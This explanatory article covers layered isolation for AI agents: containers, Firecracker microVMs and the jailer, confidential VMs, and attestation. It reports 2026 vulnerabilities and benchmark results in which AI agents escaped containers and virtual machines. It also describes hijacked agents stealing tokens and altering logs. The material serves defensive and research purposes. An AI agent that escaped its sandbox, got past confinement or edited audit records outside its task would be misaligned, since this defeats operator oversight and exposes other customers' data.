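# Layered isolation for AI agents: microVMs, enclaves and verified kernels when any layer may be compromised

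## What it means to assume that a layer is compromised

Layered isolation is a way of running software that its operator does not fully trust. The operator puts several barriers, or layers, around the program, each with its own mechanism and assumptions, so that a program that gets past one barrier still faces another. The technique is older than AI, but much of the current work on it concerns AI agents, which are AI models that act through tools. They run commands, edit files and make network requests, often with access to somebody's passwords and access tokens. *Airlock* (2026), which proposes a layered design for agents, lists the ways an agent can come to do harm through these tools. An attacker can plant instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads (prompt injection), the model can hallucinate, or the model can act against its operator.

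Agents have used bugs and misconfigurations to escape from both containers and virtual machines, according to *Airlock*. An escape is the step by which a confined program gains control of something outside its barrier. Many agents have no barrier at all. *SideKernel* (2026), which describes a sandbox for coding agents on Apple computers, reports that most users of such agents run them without one. A designer who takes escapes seriously has to plan for a compromised layer and work out in advance which protections will still hold. An attacker who has compromised a component controls it and can make it do anything that its privileges allow, which is more serious than a bug or a crash.

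### An agent on a shared server

Suppose a software company rents a virtual machine from a cloud provider and runs a coding agent in it to fix a failing test. The agent reads the source code, installs a package, runs the tests and sends its change to the company's code repository, for which it holds an access token. Other customers' virtual machines run on the same physical server.

Each command the agent runs becomes a process, a running program with its own memory. Processes cannot read one another's memory directly. To open a file or send anything over the network, a process has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel. Niemi's *Survey of Real-World Process Sandboxing* points out that system calls are the only way for a process to reach resources outside its own memory, so many sandboxes work by filtering them.

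The kernel is the core of the operating system. It runs with full privileges and decides which process may read which file, so whoever controls the kernel controls every process running on it. Linux and similar systems also have an administrator account, "root", whose processes can override access checks and load new code into the kernel. An attacker with unrestricted root privileges therefore has nearly as much control as one who has compromised the kernel.

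A container is a group of processes to which the kernel gives a restricted view of the system, with its own file tree, process list and network interfaces. All containers on a machine share the host's kernel. Developers adopted containers mainly because they make software easy to install and move. People now often use them for agents, but Niemi notes that containers are not generally designed to hold a malicious program.

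A hypervisor is privileged software that enforces isolation below the kernel by dividing one physical machine into several virtual machines, each with its own kernel. The physical machine is the host, and the system inside each virtual machine is a guest. In the example, the agent's processes and the kernel beneath them are all part of the guest. An attacker who compromises that kernel controls the company's rented virtual machine, but nothing outside it yet.

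The virtual machine monitor, a program on the host, emulates the disks and network cards that a guest kernel uses. It is an obvious target because it must process whatever requests a hostile guest sends, and a mistake in handling one may let the guest run code on the host. A microVM is a virtual machine designed to limit this risk by having few virtual devices and exposing little code to the guest. It is also built to start fast. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) places microVMs among the stronger isolation options, with speed close to that of containers, but says they are "not a panacea".

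The guest and the monitor commonly exchange requests through a standard called virtio. The guest writes its request into memory that both sides can read, and the component that provides the device reads it, does the work and writes back the result. Data cross this boundary constantly in normal operation, so a side that does not trust the other has to check whatever it reads from the shared memory.

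Everything described so far protects the server from the agent. An enclave, which here means any trusted execution environment, is instead a region whose memory the processor protects from the rest of the machine, including the host's kernel and hypervisor. An enclave may hold part of a program or a whole guest. If it holds a whole guest, it is called a confidential virtual machine, and the host can schedule and stop it but cannot read or alter its private memory.

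A remote customer cannot see whether an enclave is running the software they ordered. With attestation, the hardware signs a statement of what the enclave started with, and the customer checks this statement before sending any secrets. The statement covers only the enclave's initial state, so the signature is still valid if an attacker later takes over the software through a bug.

Another approach is to try to eliminate the bugs themselves. Formal verification produces a machine-checked proof that software meets a precise specification under stated assumptions. A verified kernel is one that has such a proof, and seL4 is the best-known example. The proof is only as good as its specification and assumptions, which normally include that the processor works correctly. Smaller kernels are easier to verify, and a separation kernel is kept as small as possible because its only job is to keep compartments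 apart.

All of these depend on the trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. "Trusted" here means relied upon, not necessarily trustworthy. A trusted computing base can be defined only for a particular guarantee. The guarantee that the agent cannot read other customers' data depends on the processor, the hypervisor and, unless something else confines it, the virtual machine monitor. It holds even if the guest's kernel is compromised. If the company uses a confidential virtual machine, the guarantee that the cloud provider cannot read its source code depends on the processor, the processor's firmware and the software inside the guest, but not on the hypervisor.

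### Two directions of protection

A sandbox protects the host from the agent, while an enclave protects the workload from the host. Niemi describes the enclave as an inverted sandbox, in both the direction of protection and the trust assumption. A sandbox assumes a good host and a bad program, and an enclave assumes the reverse.

A microVM mainly gives the first sort of protection. Its host can ordinarily read the guest's memory at any time. This helps an operator monitor an agent closely, but it also means that anyone who compromises the host gets access to the contents of every guest on it.

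An enclave on its own does little to restrain the code inside it. In Intel's SGX enclaves, which protect part of a process, the code could freely access the unprotected memory of the surrounding process, and researchers proposed adding a software sandbox within the enclave to stop the code from doing damage. A confidential virtual machine does better because the hypervisor still confines it like any other virtual machine, while the processor prevents the hypervisor from accessing its private memory. If an attacker takes over the hypervisor, that memory should stay private, but the hypervisor no longer confines the virtual machine.

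Designs that protect in both directions date back to at least 2014, when Li, McCune and colleagues built what they called a two-way sandbox in *MiniBox*. It was intended for cloud platforms where customer and provider each have reason to doubt the other, and it protects a well-behaved operating system from a bad application and an application from a malicious operating system. A separation kernel can achieve a similar result if the designer splits what would normally be one large host system into separate compartments for the network driver, the storage code and the agent. The kernel then stops the agent from tampering with the driver and stops a compromised driver from reading the agent's memory. It cannot protect any of them from a fault in the kernel itself, which is why people work to prove such kernels correct.

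Many designs include a supervisor, a program outside the agent that checks the agent's requests against policy and holds its credentials. If the supervisor is an ordinary process on the host, an agent that escapes to the host can rewrite the policy, take the credentials and edit the log of what it did. An enclave would be meant to protect the supervisor from a host that the agent now controls. The research problem in *Airlock* is whether policy enforcement and audit logs can survive when both the sandbox and the operating system beneath it are compromised.

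### Defence in depth and "assume breach"

Security engineers have two principles for this situation, which are easy to confuse. The first, defence in depth, came into computing from the military. A US Joint Staff brochure from February 2000 explains it with a medieval castle, whose builders over two centuries added ditches, a stone keep, round towers and a second curtain wall. An adversary who breaks one barrier should promptly meet another, "and another, until the attack ends". The Joint Staff also cautioned that repeating the same method on successive barriers may not work against a variety of attacks, and wanted the strengths of one safeguard to balance the weaknesses of another.

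"Assume breach" grew out of disappointment with perimeter defences. Companies and agencies used to put a strong perimeter around the office network and trust whatever was inside. The Jericho Forum was publicising the limits of this approach in 2004, and John Kindervag, then at the research firm Forrester, later coined the name "zero trust" for the alternative. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), the standard account, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), observes that once attackers get through a perimeter, they can move unhindered from one system to the next. It compares the trusted zone to an airport boarding area, where everyone who has passed the checkpoint is considered safe. It recommends making that zone as small as possible, checking each access request separately, and designing the network on the assumption that an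 attacker is already in it.

The slogan appears in *Embracing a Zero Trust Security Model* (2021), guidance from the US National Security Agency that tells defenders to operate as though an adversary already has a presence in their environment. In one of its examples, an attacker takes over an employee's device. On a traditional network, the attacker then uses the employee's credentials, gains privileges and spreads. On a zero-trust network, the attacker can still log in as the employee from that device, but can reach only the data that policy allows for that person and device. The agency accepts that a compromise has happened, but claims that zero trust limits the damage and helps defenders notice sooner.

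The principle "assume compromised resources" is a closer precedent than zero trust for assuming that a layer is compromised, because zero trust is about networks rather than a stack of layers on one server. The principle appears in *Cyber Resiliency Design Principles* (2017), from the non-profit research organisation MITRE, and again in NIST's *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems*. The resources range from chips through software modules to running services, and NIST warns that some compromises may never be detected. The principle therefore requires an analysis of how the architecture limits the consequences of each compromise. In its table of principles, NIST marks "assume compromised resources" as incompatible with an older rule, hierarchical protection, under which a component needs no protection from components more trustworthy than itself. An ordinary virtual machine follows the older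 rule, since the guest has no defence against its host. A confidential virtual machine is an attempt to give the guest that defence.

Defence in depth means adding barriers, while "assume breach" means supposing that one has failed and examining what protection remains. The two exercises can lead to quite different verdicts on the same system. Suppose an agent runs in a container, inside a microVM, on a server behind a firewall, and can read a file containing the repository token. If an attacker hijacks the agent through prompt injection, the attacker gets the token even though every barrier is intact. A simpler system fares better if it has one barrier and a supervisor outside it that holds the token and approves each use. The attacker can still request a harmful change to the repository, and the supervisor may approve it, but the attacker does not get the token.

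The principles are still compatible. NIST recommends layered defences in the same list, and "assume breach" would be of little use if no other layer remained after a breach. The assumption cannot apply to every component at once, because no guarantee survives the compromise of its whole trusted computing base. A useful analysis therefore has to name the component it assumes is compromised and the ones it still relies on. The next layer may also add less protection than expected, because two layers can share a flaw. NIST cautions that because products draw on common libraries and infrastructure, diversity "can be more apparent than real".

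### Four questions to ask after a break

For a given design and a given broken component, the assumption comes down to four questions.

- **What does the attacker now control?** The answer is a component together with its privileges. "The sandbox" is too vague, since a process in a container and the kernel under it are very different prizes.
- **What is the next barrier?** It has to be one that the attacker has not already captured along with the broken component.
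- **Which secrets are within reach?** These include tokens, keys, source code and other people's data, whether the attacker can read them directly or get another program to use them.
- **Which records survive?** Without a log that the attacker could not alter, the operator may never learn the answers to the other three.

A plain container is a good test case. Suppose the company moves the agent from its rented virtual machine to a container on its own server, which also runs a dozen other containers. The agent then installs a package that turns out to contain malicious code.

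At this stage the attacker controls the processes in the container, with whatever privileges the operator gave them. The next barrier is the host's kernel. The attacker can reach the source code, the repository token and any host directory that the operator chose to share, and if the container has open internet access, can send all of it out without escaping the container. How much the operator can lose depends on a policy written in advance, and *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* describes how fixed policies tend to be either too strict for the agent to finish its task or so loose that they give it dangerous powers. The log that the agent keeps in its own container is now suspect, but logs that the host keeps outside the container are still reliable.

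Then the attacker finds a flaw in the kernel, or a setting that leaves too much of the host exposed, and gains control of the kernel and with it the whole server. Only the kernel separated the dozen neighbouring containers, so the attacker can now reach all of them. The only remaining barriers are on other machines, and they help only if those machines check requests from this server as strictly as requests from a stranger. The attacker can read the memory and files of every container, the server's own keys and, if the supervisor ran as a process on the same host, the supervisor's credentials. The attacker can also change or delete any log on the server, and whatever the server reports from then on may be false. Copies of logs already sent to a separate machine survive, which is why NIST advises moving audit records to offline storage.

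With the virtual machine back under the container, the same flaw gives the attacker much less. The attacker controls the guest's kernel but still has to get past the hypervisor and the virtual machine monitor to reach other customers' data. The company still loses the repository token and any logs it kept only inside the guest.

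## Firecracker: a small virtual machine whose monitor is itself confined

Firecracker is a virtual machine monitor that Amazon Web Services (AWS) wrote for Lambda and Fargate, two cloud services that run many customers' code on shared servers. AWS released it as open-source software in 2018, and companies that sell sandboxes for AI agents now build on it. AWS kept the monitor small to give a hostile guest little to attack, and sandboxed the monitor itself in case a guest took it over anyway.

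*Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) describes a design intended to provide the isolation of a virtual machine with overhead close to that of a container. Linux users commonly ran virtual machines with KVM and QEMU. KVM (Kernel-based Virtual Machine) is the part of the Linux kernel that lets it act as a hypervisor. It uses the processor's virtualisation features to run guest code directly while keeping each guest inside its own memory. QEMU is a very general virtual machine monitor that can emulate more than 40 devices, including sound cards and USB controllers, and has well over a million lines of code. A guest on a cloud server needs very few of these devices.

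Firecracker keeps KVM and replaces QEMU. The 2020 version gave a guest a network card, a disk, a serial console for text, and part of a keyboard controller, which the guest used only to request a reset. It had no graphics card, no USB and no PCI bus (the usual way a computer finds and configures its devices), and it could not run Windows. The current documentation lists a few more devices, including a channel for communicating with programs on the host. The disk is deliberately presented to the guest as just a set of numbered blocks. The guest has to run its own file system on top of them, which keeps the host's large and complicated file-system code out of the guest's reach.

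AWS wrote the monitor in Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that lead to escapes, such as writing past the end of a buffer. Rust makes these bugs rarer but doesn't rule them out, because programmers have to switch off some of these checks in parts of a monitor that works directly with a guest's memory. Firecracker had about 50,000 lines of code in 2020, about 96% fewer than QEMU.

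The small size also saves time and memory. Agache and colleagues reported that a microVM could start running its application within 125 milliseconds and that the monitor added less than 5 megabytes to the memory the guest used. One host could start up to 150 microVMs a second. This is fast and light enough for an operator to give every agent task a new virtual machine and delete it afterwards, along with anything malicious the agent installed in it. In its guidance on running agents, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rates the isolation of virtual machines as excellent "with correct setup" and lists Firecracker and QEMU in the same row of its table, although the two differ a good deal in what a guest can attack.

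### The jailer

If the operator starts the monitor as root, an attacker who takes control of it can do nearly anything on the host. AWS supplies a companion program, the jailer, to limit what such an attacker can do. AWS's security bulletin *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) describes the jailer as a second line of defence in case a user escapes from the microVM.

Before the guest boots, the jailer creates a directory that holds little more than the Firecracker program and the files this one guest needs. It makes this the process's root directory, so the process cannot reach the rest of the host's files. It also puts the process in separate namespaces, the kernel feature that restricts what a container can see, to hide the host's other processes and network interfaces. Then it gives up root privileges and continues as an ordinary user. Finally, a filter makes the kernel refuse any system call outside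 a short list. In 2020 the list had 24 entries, with further limits on how the monitor could use them, while QEMU can need up to 270 system calls.

Firecracker is designed on the assumption that the guest is hostile and may take over the monitor. Its design document treats the guest's processor threads as running malicious code from the moment they start. An attacker who captures a jailed monitor controls one unprivileged process in a nearly empty directory. From there, the attacker can reach the guest's disk and network connection, which they already had, but not the host's logs. The next barrier is the host kernel, which the attacker can reach only through the permitted system calls.

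Containers rely on the same kernel features. AWS's bulletin *CVE-2025-31133, CVE-2025-52565, CVE-2025-52881* (2025), about flaws in common container software, states that AWS does not consider containers a security boundary and does not use them to separate customers. The jailer differs in that AWS uses it as a second barrier, and it confines a single program whose needs AWS knows exactly. A container has to accommodate whatever software a customer brings, so its filter must be much looser. But the jailer, like a container, relies on the host kernel to enforce it. That kernel also contains KVM, so both barriers around a Firecracker guest depend on the same large piece of software.

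Both the monitor and the jailer had flaws in 2026. In April, AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) reported that a guest's root user could crash the monitor or, if further conditions held, possibly run code on the host. The jailer was built to confine a monitor compromised in this way, provided the operator used it. The fault was in Firecracker's support for PCI, which Agache and colleagues had listed among the features Firecracker left out, and it affected versions from 1.13.0 onwards. A short device list tends to grow as customers ask for more. The January bulletin, CVE-2026-1386, described a flaw in the jailer that allowed files on the host to be overwritten. The jailer needs root privileges to set up the confinement, so mistakes in it can be serious even though it is a small program.

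### PwnEscape: a fault beneath both barriers

In August 2026 Vercel, a company that hosts web applications and sells sandboxes for running code, invited researchers to break out of its sandbox. It set aside up to $1 million over two weeks and would pay up to $50,000 for a flaw that let an attacker read or change another customer's data (Vercel, 2026). According to ITPro's *This company wants you to break out of its security sandbox*, customers' code runs in a Linux container inside a Firecracker microVM, which has its own kernel and runs on physical servers that Vercel rents whole from AWS. Vercel regards the microVM, not the container, as the security boundary.

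Paulos Yibelo of the security company pwn.ai won the maximum reward. AlmaLinux's *PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999)* (2026), a notice from the makers of a Linux distribution, traces the flaw to the host kernel's code for IPv4, the older and still very common version of the internet's addressing protocol. Cybernews' *Massive zero-day*, published before the technical details, mistakenly placed the flaw in KVM, as did Vercel's chief executive. (A zero-day is a flaw for which no fix exists when somebody finds or uses it.)

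A guest with a virtio network card can leave its host to finish preparing a packet, and attaches a description of the remaining work. The host kernel acted on this description without checking it properly, so a guest could make the kernel damage a packet that it had already inspected and accepted. The responsible code dates from 2008 and 2010. Firecracker only passed the packet to the host kernel, as it does with all guest network traffic.

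On Vercel's production servers, Yibelo could repeatedly read fragments of the host kernel's memory but did not take control of anything. Gerke's *Kritische Sicherheitslücke im Linux-Kernel* gives Vercel's figure of about 32 bytes per packet. The researchers also crashed a host, which stopped every virtual machine on it. They ran code as root only on their own machines. The notice announcing the reward had described a route from the microVM to the host and on to other customers, and many readers must have concluded that this had happened at Vercel.

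The laboratory demonstration did not use the jailer, which is meant to be the next barrier after the monitor. iTnews reports that Yibelo ran Firecracker directly as root, which is not how operators are meant to run it in production. The attack ended with his code running inside the Firecracker process, and so with root privileges. Under the jailer, the attack would have achieved much less, because the same code would have been confined to a nearly empty directory, without root and with few system calls available.

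It is much less clear that the jailer would have stopped a prepared attacker. Before capturing the Firecracker process, Yibelo could already read and write host memory that did not belong to that process. The host kernel also stores in memory its records of what each process may do, and an attacker who can alter those records can lift the jail's restrictions. Whether this would have worked against a properly jailed Firecracker is unknown, because the demonstration did not require it. The jailer could not have prevented the memory leak or the crash, because both happened in the host kernel while it handled network traffic that the jailed monitor must be able to send.

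The leak exposed any secrets that lay next to the packet in the kernel's memory. An attacker could not choose what leaked but could keep collecting data as long as the guest kept sending packets. Root access on the host would expose every guest on the server, much as the captured kernel in the earlier example exposed every container.

An operator watching for failures would have missed the laboratory attack, because Firecracker kept running afterwards and the guest stayed reachable. The leaked memory left the host in network packets. Unlike root access, the leak gave the attacker no control over the host's logs, but an ordinary log is unlikely to record such packets. An operator who recorded the network traffic on another machine would have the best chance of finding the leaked memory later.

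AWS announced in a security bulletin on October 15 that its EC2, Lambda and Fargate services were unaffected and that their users did not need to do anything, according to iTnews. AWS may configure its hosts so that guests cannot reach the faulty code at all, and much of EC2's isolation comes from AWS's own Nitro hypervisor, so the announcement does not prove that the jailer worked. It is also consistent with the leak at Vercel, because anyone who rents a whole physical server from AWS and runs their own virtual machines on it is responsible for that server's kernel, and had to install the fix and restart.

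Organisations also disagreed about how serious the flaw was. The Linux kernel's security team scored it 9.3 out of 10, or critical, while Red Hat, Amazon and SUSE scored it 8.8, assuming that an attacker needs some privileges inside the guest. The difference matters little for agents, because operators often give a coding agent root inside its sandbox so that it can install packages. The agent then has the required privileges from the start. Running it in an unprivileged container inside the microVM could force it to escape the container before it could exploit the flaw.

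### Tests in which the attacker was an agent

Clubic's *Alerte maximale dans le cloud* reports that Yibelo's team found the flaw in three days, for less than $700 in model fees, using a system built around OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, though the researchers steered the search and checked the results. Two other projects tested how far agents get when they do most of the work themselves.

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, introduces SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can escape from containers. Each of its 18 scenarios has a deliberate weakness based on a known type of flaw: four are in the software that manages groups of containers, eight in the container's settings or the program that runs it, and six in the kernel.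 The agent gets a command line inside the container, usually with root privileges, and knows that its goal is to get out, but not where the weakness is. It succeeds if it can read a particular file outside the container. Each scenario runs inside a virtual machine, so an agent that escapes the container is still confined.

Each model had five attempts at each scenario and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GPT-5 succeeded in 50% of its attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%. Smaller models did much worse, with Claude Haiku 4.5 at 18% and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B at 16%. The large models escaped easily when the weakness was a common configuration mistake that a security professional could exploit in under half an hour. On medium-difficulty scenarios, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 both succeeded 40% of the time, and no model solved the hardest ones. Many attempts cost about a dollar.

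These figures went out of date within two months. Marchand and colleagues added newer models to the paper, and one of them, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved every scenario at least once. The comparison is a little unfair to the older models, because the newer ones had 40 times the token budget (100 million tokens), and success rises with the budget. All 14 of Mythos Preview's failed attempts ended with the sandbox unresponsive, usually because the agent had broken it while trying to get out. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because in real use it would attract attention and cut the agent off.

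A low score on this benchmark is weak evidence that a container will hold. GPT-5.2 scored 27%, far below the older GPT-5, but it stopped trying in 92% of its failed attempts and often paused to ask whether it had permission. An operator cannot count on a hijacked agent to be so reluctant. The benchmark also had to be patched to close four unintended ways out that models found, including default passwords left in the surrounding virtual machine.

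The benchmark is narrow. It used planted weaknesses, left the agent unmonitored, and did not test escapes from the virtual machine. It supports the recommendation of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which the paper cites, to treat a hypervisor as the bare minimum and put containers inside it. It provides no evidence about whether an agent could escape the hypervisor.

Dinaburg (2026) investigated that question in *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*. His employer, the security company Trail of Bits, had early access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work. He asked the model to break out of a QEMU/KVM virtual machine on his own Linux computer and read a file on the host. After each success, he updated the host's software and let the model try again.

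| State of the host | What failed | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debian 12, with kernel updates missing | KVM, through a recently disclosed flaw called Januscape | The host froze after about an hour, before the agent completed an escape |
| Debian 12, with all updates installed | libslirp, a library that provides networking for QEMU guests | Escape |
| QEMU and libslirp rebuilt from the newest source code, with only the features needed | A combination of four flaws, including one in QEMU and one in the host kernel | Escape |

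The agent completed two escapes and caused one crash, but Dinaburg counts all three as escapes and has no doubt that the agent would have finished the first with more work. Nobody had published a working attack for Januscape, so the agent wrote its own. In libslirp, it combined a known flaw that Debian had not fixed with another that the library's developers had fixed without labelling it a security problem. For the last escape, it worked for around 12 hours, abandoned several failed approaches, and found three flaws that had no fix at the time.

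In one failed attempt, the agent discovered that the host was running a printing service with a known flaw, but AppArmor, a Linux feature that restricts what a given program may do, prevented it from completing an attack. The restriction held, at least until the agent found another route. The jailer applies the same idea to the virtual machine monitor.

Several features of the test limit how far its results generalise. It involved one computer, on which Dinaburg had turned off the kernel's protections against processor flaws. The agent tried to exploit this, but the results were too unreliable to use. Dinaburg also started the agent on the host and gave it remote access to the guest, because he expected the virtual machine to crash. An agent that started inside the guest would find it harder to learn what software the host runs, and it would disappear when the host froze. In the test, he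 restarted the machine after each freeze and the agent continued its work. He planned to check the final attack for cheating, which addresses one objection to starting the agent on the host but doesn't remove these advantages.

Firecracker was not the target in any of these three escapes. InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026), an account of the work, states that Firecracker "provided some containment" but that vulnerabilities remained. Neither completed escape would work unchanged against Firecracker, because it does not use libslirp or contain QEMU's device code. But it does use KVM and the rest of the host kernel, and flaws there can affect it as much as they affect QEMU.

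### Whether a smaller, well-patched virtual machine is enough

One response to these results is to keep the virtual machine but maintain it better, with fewer devices so that an attacker has fewer bugs to find, and quicker updates so that there is less time to exploit the known ones. Much of the evidence supports this. Dinaburg blames the amount of code exposed to the guest. In a passage from his conclusion quoted in Schneier on Security's *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026), he notes that even a harmless-looking feature such as a display gives an attacker more to exploit.

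Januscape is another reason for the minimal approach. Linux Pro Magazine's *New Linux Flaw Lets Attackers Escape VMs* (2026) reports that the flaw had been in KVM for 16 years, but that it threatens hosts that offer untrusted guests nested virtualisation, the ability to run virtual machines of their own. Another KVM flaw, which became known in November, requires the same feature on AMD processors. TecAdmin's *CVE-2026-99312 KVM Escape & NoisyTCP CVE-2026-99288* reports that researchers used it to read about 127 gigabytes of memory from a server belonging to the cloud company DigitalOcean. Few agents need nested virtualisation, and operators who had turned it off were protected from the November flaw even before it was discovered.

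PwnEscape shows the limits of trimming Firecracker. The attack came through the network card, which is on even the shortest list of devices anyone has proposed. An operator could remove that too, but an agent that has to download packages and push code needs some connection to the outside. The faulty code was in the host kernel, not in the device or the monitor. Even a few lines of careful Rust can pass a guest's request to that kernel, which is very large and written in C, and the guest can then exploit a kernel bug that trimming Firecracker would not remove.

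Similarly, faster patching would have prevented the freeze in Dinaburg's first attempt but not the second, because he had installed every update that Debian offered. Distributions decide which repairs to pass on partly by whether the developers marked them as security fixes, and an agent can find the ones they missed by reading the source code. Users of a commercial sandbox also depend on its vendor for updates. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026), which compares five such products, lists among its main findings each product's policy for pinning, or holding back, the version of its isolation software.

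Cybernews' *Critical Linux kernel vulnerability leads to full KVM escape* reports that Linux developers accepted a fix for PwnEscape on October 8 and merged it into the main kernel on October 14. At the end of the month, SUSE and Ubuntu were still preparing their fixes. A security engineer at Perplexity AI reported that he had rediscovered the flaw in under two hours with an AI assistant, starting from a screenshot of the reward and a one-word hint. Hosting companies had to restart servers full of customers' machines to install the new kernel, and one, Hetzner, put a temporary filter in place instead. Gerke adds that the developer of the fix called it an extra safeguard, with a fuller check of what guests send still to come. There are no confirmed reports of criminals using PwnEscape, but a delay of weeks can give attackers time to rediscover a flaw before servers are patched.

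The last of Dinaburg's escapes used three flaws that only the attacker knew about, which no update could have closed. This is the best argument for his view that operators can no longer assume a virtual machine alone will contain a capable agent. A jailed Firecracker on a current kernel is a considerably harder target than the QEMU setup he used, and his test does not show that every virtual machine will fail. But an operator choosing a sandbox today has to assume that an agent may find an unknown flaw in the host kernel during a long task, for hundreds of dollars rather than the salary of a specialist team.

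Under that assumption, Firecracker is still worth having. It removes most of the bugs that QEMU would expose, and the jailer contains many of those that remain in the monitor. Neither protects anything once an attacker controls the host kernel, so the operator has to limit what the attacker would find there. The operator can run only one customer's agents on each server, so a compromised host exposes no other customer's data, and can keep tokens and logs on a separate machine. These measures cost money, since much of Firecracker's appeal comes from packing thousands of small guests onto shared hardware. They also leave the agent's source code and working data exposed to whoever controls the host.

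## Confidential Containers: protecting a workload from its host

Whoever takes over a Firecracker host can read every guest on it. Confidential Containers is an open-source project that tries to stop the host from reading workloads by running each one in a confidential virtual machine. It builds on an older project, Kata Containers, which protects only the host.

### A virtual machine for each pod

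Both projects work with Kubernetes, a system for running containers across a cluster of servers. A user describes the containers they want, and the programs that manage the cluster, called the control plane, pick a server and tell it to start them. Kubernetes groups containers into pods. The containers in a pod run on one server and share a network address. Normally all the pods on a server also share its kernel.

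Kata, which dates from 2017, gives each pod its own virtual machine and therefore its own kernel. A program on the host, the shim, starts the virtual machine with a monitor such as QEMU. It forwards requests from Kubernetes to a small program inside the guest, which starts the containers. Kata calls this small program an agent, but it isn't an AI agent, so "guest helper" is a less confusing name.

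A flaw from February 2026 shows how the extra kernel can limit an attack. According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24834* (2026), someone inside a container could become root in the guest if Kata was using a monitor called Cloud Hypervisor. That exposed everything in the pod, but the virtual machine still separated the attacker from the host. Kata's developers believed that the host and the other guests were safe, though they had a reservation about Arm processors, where QEMU could not make the storage in question read-only.

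Plain Kata does not protect the guest from its host. Zvonko Kaiser, an NVIDIA engineer who helps steer both projects, pointed out on a panel reported by Superuser in April 2026 that the infrastructure's owner can still read a Kata guest's memory. The host also downloads the container image (the packaged files from which a container starts) and shares it with the guest, so a malicious host can read the software or change it before it runs.

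### Turning the virtual machine into an enclave

Confidential Containers keeps Kata's structure but runs the guest on a processor with AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX, or on IBM hardware with a similar feature. SEV-SNP and TDX both encrypt the guest's private memory with a key that the host's software cannot obtain. SEV-SNP also keeps a table of which guest owns each memory page and stops the host from writing to a guest's private pages. TDX puts a small module signed by Intel between the hypervisor and the guest to manage the private memory. In both cases, the host still supplies the guest's disks and network connection.

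Confidential Containers puts each Kubernetes pod in its own enclave. The project's *Design Overview* presents this as a compromise between an enclave around a whole server and one around each container. A server-wide enclave would include the programs that carry out the control plane's instructions, which would enlarge the trusted computing base and give an attacker more to target. An enclave around each container would be smaller, but containers that work together would have to send their traffic outside it and protect that traffic themselves. With an enclave around the pod, its containers can communicate privately, while the control plane, the hypervisor and every other pod stay outside and untrusted.

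Most of this hardware cannot start a confidential guest inside another virtual machine, which is a problem for a company that rents its Kubernetes servers as virtual machines. The project instead asks the cloud provider to start a separate confidential virtual machine alongside the company's server, an arrangement called peer pods. Confidential Containers' *Documentation* lists support for this on Microsoft's, Google's and IBM's clouds, and lists AWS support as still under development.

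### From a measured boot to the first secret

Suppose the software company from the earlier example moves its coding agent into a confidential pod. The agent needs the repository token, and the company wants to send the token only to a genuine enclave running the right software. The company runs Trustee, the project's attestation and key service, on a machine it trusts outside the cluster.

The process begins when the host boots the guest. The hardware and firmware measure the guest's firmware, kernel, kernel command line (the settings the kernel starts with) and root file system. These measurements are cryptographic hashes that change if anyone alters the software. On SEV-SNP, AMD's security processor measures the firmware, which then checks the other three as it boots. TDX measures the firmware before launch and records the kernel and its command line, which contains a hash of the file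 system, in separate registers.

Every workload boots from the same standard guest image, so these measurements do not identify the company's pod. A separate configuration file identifies it, and also gives the address of Trustee and a policy on which requests the guest will accept from the host. According to Confidential Containers' *Init-Data*, the hash of this file goes into a field that the processor later includes in its signed evidence, and the pod will not start if the file and the hash do not match. A malicious host could still supply its own file and a matching hash. The guest would start, but Trustee would receive an unexpected hash and could withhold the token.

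When the workload requests a secret, the guest contacts Trustee, which replies with a challenge. The guest then has the processor sign a statement that contains the measurements and is tied to this challenge, so a host cannot replay an old statement from a guest that has since changed. The exchange also ties the statement to a secure channel, because the host carries all the guest's network traffic and could otherwise read the reply.

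Confidential Containers' *Architecture* divides Trustee's decision into stages. A verifier first checks that the signature leads back to the hardware manufacturer and extracts the measurements. Trustee then applies an attestation policy, which compares the measurements with reference values the owner supplied, and records the result in a token. It applies a separate release policy to this token to decide whether the guest may have the secret it requested.

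The company's release policy needs to check the hash of the configuration file, as well as require genuine hardware and the standard guest image. Without that check, the host could boot the same image with its own container and a policy that permits everything, and would receive the repository token.

Once Trustee approves a request, it encrypts the secret for that guest. The first secret is often a key for the container image. Unlike a plain Kata guest, the guest downloads and unpacks the image itself, and it uses the key to decrypt the image or check its signature. Microsoft's *Security policy for Confidential Containers on Azure Kubernetes Service* describes another check, in which the policy contains the expected hash of the image's files and the guest verifies them at runtime. Without such protection, the host could replace the image undetected, because the hardware measurement usually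 does not cover it.

### The requests a host can still make

Kubernetes has to be able to start and stop containers, so the guest has to accept some commands from its host. But Kubernetes also lets an administrator run a command inside a running container, copy files into it or read its output, which developers do when debugging. A malicious host could use the same features to print the repository token, and memory encryption would not prevent this because the guest itself would output the data.

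The policy inside the guest is meant to prevent this. It can allow a single container image, identified by its hash, and refuse every command from outside. Most users generate the policy from the pod's description with the genpolicy tool and, according to the documentation, should review the result. Red Hat's *Update kata-agent policy docs for CoCo*, a work item for the company's commercial version, called the default policy permissive and recommended one that refuses outside commands, log reading and changes to the policy.

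This interface failed twice in 2026. In April, NVD's *CVE-2026-41326* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, reported that Kata versions 3.4.0 to 3.28.0 let a host write files to off-limits places in the guest's workload. The host could replace programs there and extract data, even from a confidential virtual machine. In August, Huber's *CVE-2026-77176* (2026) reported that policies from genpolicy did not properly check what the host attached to a container's file system, so a malicious host could expose confidential data or plant its own.

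Neither flaw involved breaking the encryption. Attestation would not have helped in the August case, because the hash would have matched the policy that the owner generated. The policy was at fault, and the design had no further barrier between the host and the data in the container.

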